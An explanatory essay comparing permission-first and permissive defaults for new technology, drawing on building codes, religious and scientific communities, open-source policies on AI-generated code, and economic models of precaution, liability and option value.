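A builder usually needs a permit before starting work, whatever the design, but building codes differ in what makes a design acceptable. A prescriptive code specifies materials and methods, such as the thickness of a timber beam and the distance between beams. A performance-based code specifies a result, such as a floor that carries a certain load and resists fire for an hour, and the designer can choose how to achieve it. An unfamiliar material is much easier to use under a performance-based code, if somebody can show it works.

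A big practical advantage of prescriptive codes is that an inspector can use a tape measure to check compliance. Judging whether a new kind of wall will resist fire is much harder, and a small town may have nobody qualified to do it.

Most American states base their building rules on the International Building Code, which is largely prescriptive but has a general exception for materials, designs and methods that it does not mention. A builder may use such an alternative if the local building official finds that it meets the intent of the code and is at least equivalent in strength, fire resistance, durability, safety and certain other qualities. If there is too little evidence of this, the official can require tests at the builder's expense.

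Tall timber buildings show how such an exception can lead to a general rule. Engineers can now make very large structural panels and columns by gluing layers of wood together. Thick timber burns slowly, because the charred outside protects the wood beneath, but older codes treated tall wooden buildings as a fire hazard. After full-scale fire tests, the 2021 code allowed some timber buildings of up to 18 storeys. The developers of Ascent, a 25-storey tower completed in Milwaukee in 2022, won the city's approval, helped by tests in which timber columns withstood fire for three hours.

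This approach suits fire resistance, which a laboratory can test in an afternoon, but it does not suit durability. New Zealand adopted a performance-based code in the early 1990s, and builders began to use new kinds of cladding, often over untreated timber frames. The code required walls to keep out damaging moisture and structural parts to last at least 50 years. Councils could not observe either result before issuing a permit, and many of the walls let in water and rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

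New Zealand's building code prohibited leaky walls, and the FAA's conditions prohibited batteries that overheat uncontrollably, but in both cases officials accepted weak evidence that a new design would meet the requirement. New Zealand later tightened its rules on timber treatment and cladding, a partial return to prescriptive rules.

### Exceptions for designs nobody foresaw

Rules for aircraft, cars and buildings handle unforeseen designs in the same way. A design that does not fit the rules is forbidden at first, but the rules set out how its maker can apply for an exception and what the maker must prove. American car law also allows a temporary exemption for new safety features, which the headlight makers could in principle have used.

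| Exception | What the maker must show | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Special conditions, US aircraft | The design meets extra rules written for it | One aircraft model |
| New-technology approval, EU cars | At least equivalent safety and environmental protection | One country at first, possibly the whole EU later |
| Temporary exemption, US cars | Safety at least equal to the standard | 2,500 cars a year, for up to two years |
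| Alternative materials, US buildings | Equivalence in strength, fire resistance and other qualities | Usually one building |

These exceptions mostly compare levels of safety, so the new design need not resemble the old one. This makes them more open to novelty than the American route for medical devices, in which a company compares its device with an earlier one. It also makes safety harder to prove, because a new design may fail in new ways. A timber column can go through the same fire test as a steel one, but an engineer who tests a lithium-ion battery only for the dangers of a lead-acid battery will miss the ways that only the lithium-ion battery can fail.

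Because each approval is narrow, a mistake affects only one aircraft model or one building, and officials gain experience before many people depend on the design. The drawback is that regulators and companies have to repeat similar work. The FAA wrote battery conditions for the Airbus A380 in 2006 and similar ones for the Boeing 787 a year later. It was still handling lithium batteries one model at a time when it issued *Special Conditions* (2016) for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on Boeing's 737-8. Likewise, a company with a new building material must seek approval in every city until the building code includes it, although independent laboratories can help by publishing evaluations that many officials accept.

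An exception can also be too narrow to be worth using. A carmaker is unlikely to recover the cost of developing a new headlight from 2,500 cars a year, and it could not be sure the lights would still be legal on new cars when the exemption ended. The temporary exemption therefore did little to help companies that wanted to sell adaptive headlights across the United States, and they had to wait for NHTSA to change the standard.

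## How do communities decide about new technology without written law?

Members of a church, a research field or a volunteer software project often have no complete set of rules to read and no official to ask, whereas a carmaker with an unusual headlight can read the safety standard and apply for an exception. When something new appears, community members have to guess from the rules they know whether it is allowed, and experiments show that the guess depends on how they learned those rules.

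### How people infer an unstated default

In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) taught people small sets of rules and asked about acts the rules did not mention. People who learned only prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed, while people who learned only permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the experiment with 80 adults. Everyone read about a farm with four barns (red, blue, yellow and green), where the mice follow a book of only two rules. For half the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and for the other half, the rules forbade both visits. Participants then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 5.74 after two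 prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions, although neither rule mentioned the green barn.

According to the researchers, people expect a teacher to know the rules and choose the most informative examples. A helpful teacher listing closed barns would have mentioned the green one if it were closed too. This reasoning is sensible for barns but works badly for inventions. Whoever wrote the mice's rule book presumably knew that the green barn existed. Someone who wrote a guide for programmers in 2015 had never seen an AI agent write software, so the guide's omission of agents is no evidence of what its author would have wanted.

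Nichols and Gaus also taught some people one prohibition and one permission. These people still tended to infer that unmentioned acts were allowed, but less so when the act might cause harm. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols relate such results to an old question in moral philosophy, whether people think they are free to act unless a rule forbids it or think they always need a justification. The experiments suggest that American adults mostly assume they are free to act, at least when the act is harmless, but they don't show that this assumption is wise.

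Children start out stricter than adults. Stegall and colleagues told 33 children aged four to six that mice have to go into the red and yellow barns, and 23 said it was not okay for a mouse to enter the green one. Adults who read equivalent rules leaned slightly towards permission. In *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a larger study of 120 children, those who learned prohibitions gave restrictive answers about new acts until the age of five. Stegall and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to Western cultures, and that adults in societies with stricter norms might read more into the same rules.

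A community can also acquire a ban that nobody decided on. Someone who is told "Don't dax!" (an invented verb) can't tell whether daxing is forbidden or merely unwise. According to *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, a learner who is inclined to hear this as a prohibition may repeat it to others, who do the same, until the advice becomes a rule.

### Religious defaults

Islamic jurists use one default for ordinary life and the other for worship. In ordinary life, most hold that things are permitted unless there is good evidence that God has forbidden them, and they cite a verse of the Quran (2:29) in which God creates everything on earth for people. Acts of worship are forbidden unless they have a basis in scripture or the Prophet's practice. A Muslim may therefore eat a newly discovered fruit without finding a text about it, but may not add a sixth obligatory prayer to the daily five.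 Jurists usually explain the difference by saying that people can learn from experience whether a tool or a trade serves them, but only God can decide how people should worship him.

A dispute over coffee tested the permissive half of this scheme. In 1511 Kha'ir Beg, an official in Mecca, asked a group of jurists whether people could lawfully drink it. The jurists reasoned that coffee, like any other plant, was permitted unless it harmed people, and left that question to physicians. Two physicians testified that it was harmful, and Kha'ir Beg banned it. His superiors in Cairo then prohibited the rowdy gatherings at which people drank coffee, but not the drink itself. The default put the burden of proof on coffee's opponents, but they met it for a while with the testimony of two cooperative physicians.

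Islamic jurists can disagree about which default applies to a new technology. When mosques began to broadcast the call to prayer through loudspeakers in the twentieth century, some scholars objected to it as an innovation in worship. Most saw the loudspeaker as a tool for something Muslims already did, and allowed it.

Moses Sofer (1762–1839), a rabbi in Pressburg, now Bratislava, gave Orthodox Judaism its best-known restrictive slogan, "the new is forbidden by the Torah". It is a pun on an ancient farming law that forbids Jews to eat grain from the new harvest until the second day of Passover, but Sofer's ban has no end date. He used the slogan against reformers who wanted, for instance, to move the reading platform away from the centre of the synagogue.

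Sofer opposed change in religious practice, and the strictly Orthodox communities that revere him use trains, electricity and modern medicine. They have been more cautious about the internet. In Israel a rabbinical committee has certified "kosher" mobile phones since the mid-2000s, most of which can make calls but not browse the web. The community can enforce this approved list without help from the state, because some religious schools refuse children whose parents own other phones.

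### The Amish and the telephone

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group of some 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, accept some new technology despite their reputation for refusing all of it. They reject car ownership, television and mains electricity, but many Amish workshops run power tools on compressed air, many farms have solar panels, and members can hire a driver.

The Amish decide locally whether to accept new technology. Each church district has about twenty to forty families and follows an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules on dress, transport, machines and other matters. Members reaffirm it twice a year, before communion, when they also settle disagreements about new things. Items that seem harmless, such as gas barbecues and trampolines, have generally come into use without a decision.

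The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, took years to decide about the telephone. In the first years of the twentieth century, some families installed telephones at home, and no rule prevented it. Neighbours shared a line and could listen to one another's calls, so gossip spread. Church leaders also worried that calls would replace visits and bring the outside world into the house. Around 1910 they told members to remove the telephones. A more liberal group left the church at about the same time and kept theirs.

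The ban covered telephones in the home, but people could still use a neighbour's or a public one. In the 1930s several families asked for a shared telephone so they could reach doctors and the fire brigade. Leaders gradually accepted telephones in small sheds at the end of a lane or between farms, each serving several households. This location reduces the need for rules about telephone use. Nobody hears the telephone ring during supper, and people keep their calls short in an unheated shed when a neighbour is waiting outside.

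Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, argues that the Amish judge a technology by whether it supports their values and holds their community together. Their response to the telephone fits this account. Members could use it at first, but the church restricted it after seeing its effects, then relaxed the restriction for uses it thought worthwhile. This is closer to permitting by default, with unusually quick and thorough review, than to rejecting new technology. It also resembles a regulatory sandbox, because a mistake in one district affects only a few dozen families, and neighbouring districts can watch what happens.

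Practice varies, however, and the strictest Amish groups reject much that others accept. People who dislike the rules can also leave, so those who remain mostly find them tolerable. A country can't count on having such varied rules or on people who dislike them being able to leave.

Mobile phones have made the compromise harder to maintain because they are easier to hide than a telephone wire running to a farmhouse. Businesses add to the pressure because their customers expect quick answers. Lindsay Ems's *Virtually Amish* (2022) describes business owners' workarounds, such as having outsiders run their websites so they can sell online without bringing the internet into their homes.

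### Scientists who asked each other to stop

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

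In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of work:

- putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that do not naturally carry them
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

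The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. It took two years to get from alarm to agreed rules, while the FDA took seven to extend an existing tobacco law to e-cigarettes.

Asilomar had several advantages that are hard to reproduce. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on the same funders and journals. A researcher who ignored the pause would have had trouble publishing or getting another grant. Some people thought scientists should not have settled the matter among themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments.

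It is also unclear how much harm the pause prevented. No epidemic followed, but one would expect that whether the precautions worked or the danger was never great. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it as an overreaction. Even if he was right, the pause probably did little harm, because it was short and covered only some experiments.

Biologists have since made a similar request about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains only right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, the handedness would be reversed. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals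 and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders make clear they will not support such work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Scientists discussed the proposal in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the original Asilomar conference, then at conferences in Paris that June and in Manchester in September.

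This ban is easier to agree on than most because it comes early, before any company sells mirror bacteria or any patient relies on them. Deciding what it should cover is harder. Single mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would help manufacture such drugs but would also bring scientists closer to making a complete mirror cell. Forbidding only the finished bacterium may therefore leave somebody a short step from making one, but forbidding every molecule on the way would also block medicines that pose no comparable risk.

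### AI-generated work in open-source projects

Anyone may read, change and share the code of open-source software. Most projects let strangers propose changes without asking first, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which to accept. This permissive default depended on the unspoken assumption that writing a proposal takes more effort than reviewing it. AI agents can now produce thousands of lines in minutes, while a maintainer may need days to check them. When a senior contributor to Node.js, which runs much of the web's software, submitted 19,000 lines generated by an AI agent, more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban such code.

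Maintainers have responded with written policies, which are more formal than an *Ordnung* but have no legal force. Three of these policies take very different approaches.

In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of generative AI. Its council gave three reasons: the unclear copyright status of the output, the output's poor quality, and ethical objections to how companies build the models. The council said it could make an exception for a tool that avoids all three problems.

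NetBSD, another operating system, began requiring prior approval a month later. Its developers presume that AI-generated code is "tainted", meaning that its licence might not allow the project to use it. Nobody may add such code without written permission from the core team.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows AI-assisted code if contributors disclose it and a human takes responsibility for each contribution. These rules date from the winter of 2025–26. The kernel's maintainers later stopped requiring contributors to name the model they used, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* is similarly permissive, and advises contributors to check that a tool's terms of use do not conflict with the project's licence.

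The permissive approach is much the most common. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and added 36 well-known projects and organisations. They found 281 policies in all:

| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
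| Require close human involvement | 67.3% |
| Require disclosure | 48.8% |
| Forbid AI in discussions and comments | 27.8% |

The researchers found a policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, so contributors to about seven in eight still have to infer the default. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier survey, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The later survey found a higher share, but it covered more projects, so the increase doesn't show that projects have become more relaxed.

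*The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey of more than 80 organisations by the industry analyst RedMonk, also finds that most policies permit AI. It reports that complete bans cluster in low-level system software, where reviewers have the least time. The Linux kernel is low-level system software without a complete ban, so scarce reviewing time alone doesn't determine the policy.

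These rules change quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy. Half had already changed at least once, even though 84 of the 92 were created in 2026. Many of the changes that came with an explanation tightened quality checks or clarified what contributors must disclose. A few restricted AI further, for example by barring it from tasks labelled as easy, which projects often keep for beginners. The maintainers of NetBox, a program for documenting computer networks, instead replaced a ban with instructions for AI agents.

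Wikipedia started out even more permissive, since anyone can change most articles at once and other editors undo the bad changes afterwards. That works when a bad change takes about as long to make as to undo. In August 2025 editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete an unreviewed AI-generated article without the usual week of discussion if they found obvious signs of one, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026 the editors went beyond faster removal and barred the use of AI to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation.

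### What norms can enforce

A community without legal powers can still tell its members what it expects, shame those who ignore it and exclude those who persist. Open-source maintainers do all of this with very little procedure. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work in the projects' policies. Of these, 91 were threats to close a proposal with little or no review, and 39 were threats to ban or block the contributor. Only six required approval in advance. The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, add people who submit bad AI-generated work to a public "denouncement list" that other projects may also use.

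Such penalties work on people who value their reputation in the community. A banned programmer who cares only about getting one change accepted can open a new account. An AI agent has no standing to lose, and its operator may not know which projects it has approached. Hora and colleagues counted 26 measures against autonomous agents, and some maintainers write instructions for the agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, tell any agent working without human oversight to remove the project from its list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys the instruction.

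Rules that rely on honesty burden honest people most, because a contributor who discloses that she used AI invites scrutiny she might have escaped by hiding it. Deno, which runs programs written in JavaScript, tries to correct this by promising not to penalize people for using AI tools and by rejecting proposals when maintainers suspect concealed AI use. But maintainers who act on suspicion will sometimes reject work that a person wrote entirely by herself.

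Secrecy undermined the Asilomar norms on a much larger scale in the Soviet Union. Soviet biologists attended the conference at about the same time as their government was expanding a secret biological weapons programme, which later used the new genetic techniques. The programme's scientists did not need to publish in Western journals or apply for Western grants, so the pressures that restrained other laboratories did not affect them.

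Large rewards can also tempt insiders to break a community's norms. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher who wanted to be the first, announced the birth of edited twins. Other scientists condemned him within days, but too late to prevent the births, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. AI companies face a similar temptation to break their voluntary safety commitments, since doing so may win customers from rivals that keep theirs.

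A community that can't punish cheats may still be able to make cheating less profitable. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI tools made it easy to send convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and a stranger with a new account lost nothing if a report was rejected. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

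## When is asking first worth the delay?

Asking first is worth the delay when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, but people disagree about how large each harm usually is, who should have to prove it, and what to do when nobody can estimate either.

### The case for going ahead

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is a leading defender of the permissive default for technology. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal later with any problems that do appear.

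His main example is the internet, whose rules prohibited commercial use until 1989. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and antisocial. The people who made this rule probably could not imagine online shops or search engines, so they did not know what it was preventing, and nobody complained about missing services that had never existed. The losses became visible only after the network opened to business in the early 1990s.

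Thierer also thinks people learn what is wrong with a technology mainly by using it. An approval rule can block harmless products and still miss serious faults that nobody thought to test for.

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) favors permitting AI by default, but reserves the strictest controls for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. It would apply these controls to autonomous weapons, but not to the vast majority of AI.

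The internet is a favourable example for permitting by default, because programmers could correct most early faults in websites within days. Asbestos also went on sale without anyone's approval, and later corrections came too late for the people it had already killed. Thierer's exceptions don't settle the hardest cases either, since somebody who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can accept his whole argument and still want approval first. The dispute is then about the burden of proof. Thierer wants critics to demonstrate the danger with a proper risk analysis, which is hard to do for a system nobody has used.

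### The case for caution

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, they should not postpone cost-effective measures against possible serious or irreversible damage just because the science is incomplete. The FAA reasoned this way when it wrote its battery rules for the 787. Few people reject the weak version, but it gives little guidance about how much caution to take.

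The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The Wingspread Statement, written at a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, comes close to this. It calls for precautions wherever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's supporters. The main argument for putting the burden on them is fairness. A company that wants to release something new has the money and knowledge to test it and will profit if it succeeds, while many of the people who would suffer from a mistake never agreed to the risk.

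In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government might bar the cooling patch because nobody has proved it safe, but nobody has proved that going without it in a heatwave is safe either. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, often those of the new technology. He still supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

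His objection succeeds against strong precaution as a general guide to decisions. It is weaker against a law that requires prior approval, because a company can always obey that law by doing nothing. Supporters of such a law still need to show that doing nothing is safer.

Other critics think that both camps misdescribe what governments do. No legal system is wholly precautionary or wholly permissive, and officials can use recalls, taxes, technical standards and lawsuits as well as bans and approvals. These critics see little evidence that precaution has done much damage, and think governments should choose whichever tools suit each technology. Larouche and Yu describe the two approaches as habits of different industries. Drug companies have to show a benefit before they sell, while digital companies release first, and these approaches conflict when digital companies enter fields such as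 medicine. Larouche and Yu think neither suits AI, and explore a third approach based on "responsible innovation", in which developers consider a technology's effects on society throughout its development.

The critics are right that governments mix the two defaults, but they are less convincing on the evidence. Peltzman's estimate of how many new drugs were lost after 1962 suggests real damage, even if it is flawed. A mixed system also needs a rule for products that fit none of its categories.

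### When lawsuits are enough

The main alternative to approval is liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. If a company expects to pay for every injury, it has a reason to take care without an official telling it how. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

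- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability works well when the company understands its product better than officials do, because it can then choose the cheapest precautions. Regulation has the advantage when officials know more, for instance because they see accident reports from a whole industry.
- **Ability to pay.** A company with $10 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage. If the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million, but the company's expected loss is only $10,000. It would therefore refuse to spend $100,000 on a precaution that removed the danger entirely.
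- **The chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if each of them loses very little, if the injury appears decades later or if they cannot tell who caused it.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend time only on products that have apparently hurt somebody, while an approval authority has to examine the harmless ones too.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* concludes that governments' choices between liability and regulation have been broadly "socially rational". A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both is usually better than either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks, and companies escape some lawsuits or cannot pay damages in full.

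For advanced AI, these conditions do not all favour the same approach. A developer usually knows more about its own system than any official does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, and a victim may struggle to show which system caused the harm or how. The European Union proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove but, according to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), formally withdrew it in October 2025. Its revised product liability law covers software and does not require proof of fault, but victims must still prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that vetting before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, and that existing liability rules are inadequate too.

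Liability can also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Control after the fact can therefore also cause the kind of unseen losses that Thierer attributes to approval.

Courts and legislatures also differ in what they can easily find out. Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov argue in *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* that courts suit "risky" technologies, whose possible harms are obvious but whose frequency is unknown. Self-driving cars are one example, because everybody knows what a crash is and each lawsuit brings the judge more facts. They would leave "uncertain" technologies such as 3D printing, whose harms nobody can list in advance, to legislatures, because the decision depends on how much uncertainty the public will tolerate.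 Courts are also bad at getting expensive research done. A smoker suing for £50,000 will not pay for a £100,000 study, even if its results would save thousands of other people.

### Comparing the two costs

When people can estimate the risks, a simple model shows what the choice of default depends on. Suppose that inventors regularly produce new products, some good and some harmful, and let:

- q = the share of products that are harmful
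- h = the harm a harmful product does per month
- b = the benefit a good product brings per month
- D = the months it takes to detect a harmful product and remove it
- R = the months a review takes
- L = the months a product stays useful
- m = the share of harmful products that reviewers wrongly pass
- r = the share of good products that reviewers wrongly refuse.

If everything goes on sale at once, the only loss comes from harmful products in the months before their removal. The average cost per product is

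permissive cost = qhD

If everything needs approval first, good products lose R months of benefit while they wait, or all L months if reviewers refuse them. Some harmful products also get through and stay on sale for D months. The average cost is

restrictive cost = (1 − q)b[(1 − r)R + rL] + qmhD

Take q = 0.1, b = 1, D = 12, R = 10, L = 60, m = 0.2 and r = 0.05. If a harmful product does 20 times as much harm per month as a good one does good, free sale costs 0.1 × 20 × 12 = 24. Review costs 0.9 × (9.5 + 3) = 11.25 in lost benefits plus 4.8 in harm, or 16.05, so asking first is better. If h is only 10, free sale costs 12 and review costs 13.65, so asking first is worse. The two are equal at

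h = (1 − q)b[(1 − r)R + rL] ÷ [(1 − m)qD] ≈ 11.7

This break-even point moves a long way when one of the other numbers changes:

| Change to the example | Review is better if h is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.7 |
| Review takes 2 months instead of 10 | 4.6 |
| Removing a harmful product takes 2 months instead of 12 | 70.3 |
| One product in 50 is harmful instead of one in ten | 63.8 |
| Reviewers refuse 20% of good products instead of 5% | 18.8 |
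| Reviewers pass 60% of harmful products instead of 20% | 23.4 |

Requiring approval is thus easier to justify for slow, hidden harms than for faults that users notice and companies fix quickly. Wrong refusals lose a lot of benefit because they last for the product's whole life. In the original example, reviewers refuse only one good product in 20, but those refusals account for almost a quarter of the lost benefit.

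The model understates the drawbacks of the restrictive default by omitting the cost of the tests and the products that companies never develop because approval would cost too much. It also understates the drawbacks of the permissive default by assuming that somebody eventually detects and removes every harmful product, which American officials have not managed with e-cigarettes.

### Short-lived products and permanent harm

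The formulas need correcting if L is shorter than R or D, because a product neither helps nor harms anyone after people stop using it. Suppose a better version replaces each product after six months. A ten-month review would then outlast the product, so requiring approval would amount to a ban. The ban would lose 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 in benefits, while free sale would cause 0.1 × h × 6 = 0.6h in harm, and the two are equal at h = 9.

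This is lower than the original 11.7 because the short life limits how much benefit the review can destroy, even though it also means that no good products reach people through the review. A faster review would help much more. If reviewers took two months, each approved product would have four months on sale, and asking first would be better whenever h was above about 3.8.

These figures assume that the harm ends when the product does. If the replacement has the same fault, as a new version of a program often does, the harm continues from one version to the next. A separate review for each version would then keep the whole series off the market. Medical device regulators try to solve this problem by approving changes in advance.

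Suppose the harm is irreversible, so that each harmful product does damage for 240 months from its release, even if the harm is detected and whatever anyone does afterwards. The loss is then 24h under free sale and 11.25 + 4.8h under review. Asking first is better whenever h is above about 0.6, so it can be worthwhile even if a harmful product does less damage per month than a good one does good.

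Permanent harm also makes a careful review more valuable than a quick one. Suppose h = 20 and officials could halve m to 0.1 by doubling the review to 20 months. This would raise the cost of review from 16.05 to 22.2 if the harm were removable, but lower it from 107.25 to 67.8 if the harm were permanent.

### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility can justify waiting even for somebody who is indifferent to risk. They considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it, when development can't be undone. Preserving the area now keeps both choices open, so any useful information that arrives later can still affect the decision. Economists call this benefit option value.

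Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year and a 20% chance of doing harm of 30 a year. If its release is irreversible, releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 over two years. But if researchers will find out during the first year whether it is harmful, a government can wait and release it in the second year only if it is safe. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice that of releasing it immediately.

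Waiting loses its advantage if the government can withdraw the technology. The government could then release it at once, gain an expected 2 in the first year and keep it only if it proved safe. This is worth 2 + 8 = 10. Waiting is also worse if only use reveals the harm, because the government would begin the second year knowing no more than before.

A limited release, such as a regulatory sandbox, may solve that last problem. If a tenth of the population tries the technology in the first year and this is enough to reveal any harm, that year's expected value is 0.2. In the second year, the government releases it to everybody if it is safe, which adds 8 to the expected value, or stops there if it is harmful, which subtracts 0.6 because the first users cannot go back. The total is 7.6, nearly as much as if researchers had found the answer without any release.

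### Slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies option value to a whole economy. In the model, industries can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive. As time passes quietly, people become more confident that there will be none:

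dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the economists' illustration, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to occur. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. An industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from a disaster, so the industries that could do the least damage should switch first.

Their illustration also assumes that half the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and that the annual damage is one to five times an industry's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, adoption should take about 40 years to reach every industry. By their formula, about 3% of industries should have switched after 20 years and 29% after 30. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

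Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

The 60-year figure is sensitive to the numbers chosen for the model. The model discounts the future at 4% a year while the damage grows at 3.8% a year forever, so the total present value of the damage is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038) = 500 times the first year's damage. At 2.6% growth, the multiple is only about 71. Both technologies also start at the same quality, so switching in the early years gains little. The model gives a good reason for caution about irreversible uses, but it is poor evidence that AI in particular should take half a century to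 spread.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too fast because they ignore some of the damage to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax tailored to each industry could correct both problems. If governments cannot design one, it may help to let industries where the technology would do little damage decide when to adopt it, and bar the most dangerous ones from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it restricts whole industries rather than running supervised trials as financial regulators do.

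Their most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Gans assumes instead that people learn from use, and finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that this generally favours faster adoption. The case for speed is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's summary of his study, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to judge until companies use it.

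### Free experiments up to a limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, also assume that developers learn by developing, but they add that the regulator cannot see what a developer has learned. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result, whatever the developer might discover, combines an up-front fee, no charge for additional experiments, and a hard limit on how far development may go.

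Suppose a technology is worth 10 each to the company and to society if it is safe. If it is harmful, the company loses 5 and society loses 30. The company wants to continue whenever it thinks the chance of safety is above one-third, but continuing benefits society on average only if that chance is above three-quarters.

If the company's confidence falls below one-third, both it and society would want to stop. The regulator can therefore let the company experiment, because if bad news makes it give up, society would have wanted the same. A tax on each experiment might make it give up too early. Between one-third and three-quarters, the company carries on when it should stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". The regulator cannot reliably tell a company that is 60% confident from one that is 90% confident, because both will ask to continue, so the hard limit stops both.

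The limit is especially useful against rare disasters. Each disaster-free month makes a developer slightly more confident, so without a limit it may never find a reason to stop. But the limit also holds back technologies that are safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore want regulators to adjust the limit as they learn more themselves, which requires officials with enough expertise to judge the evidence independently.

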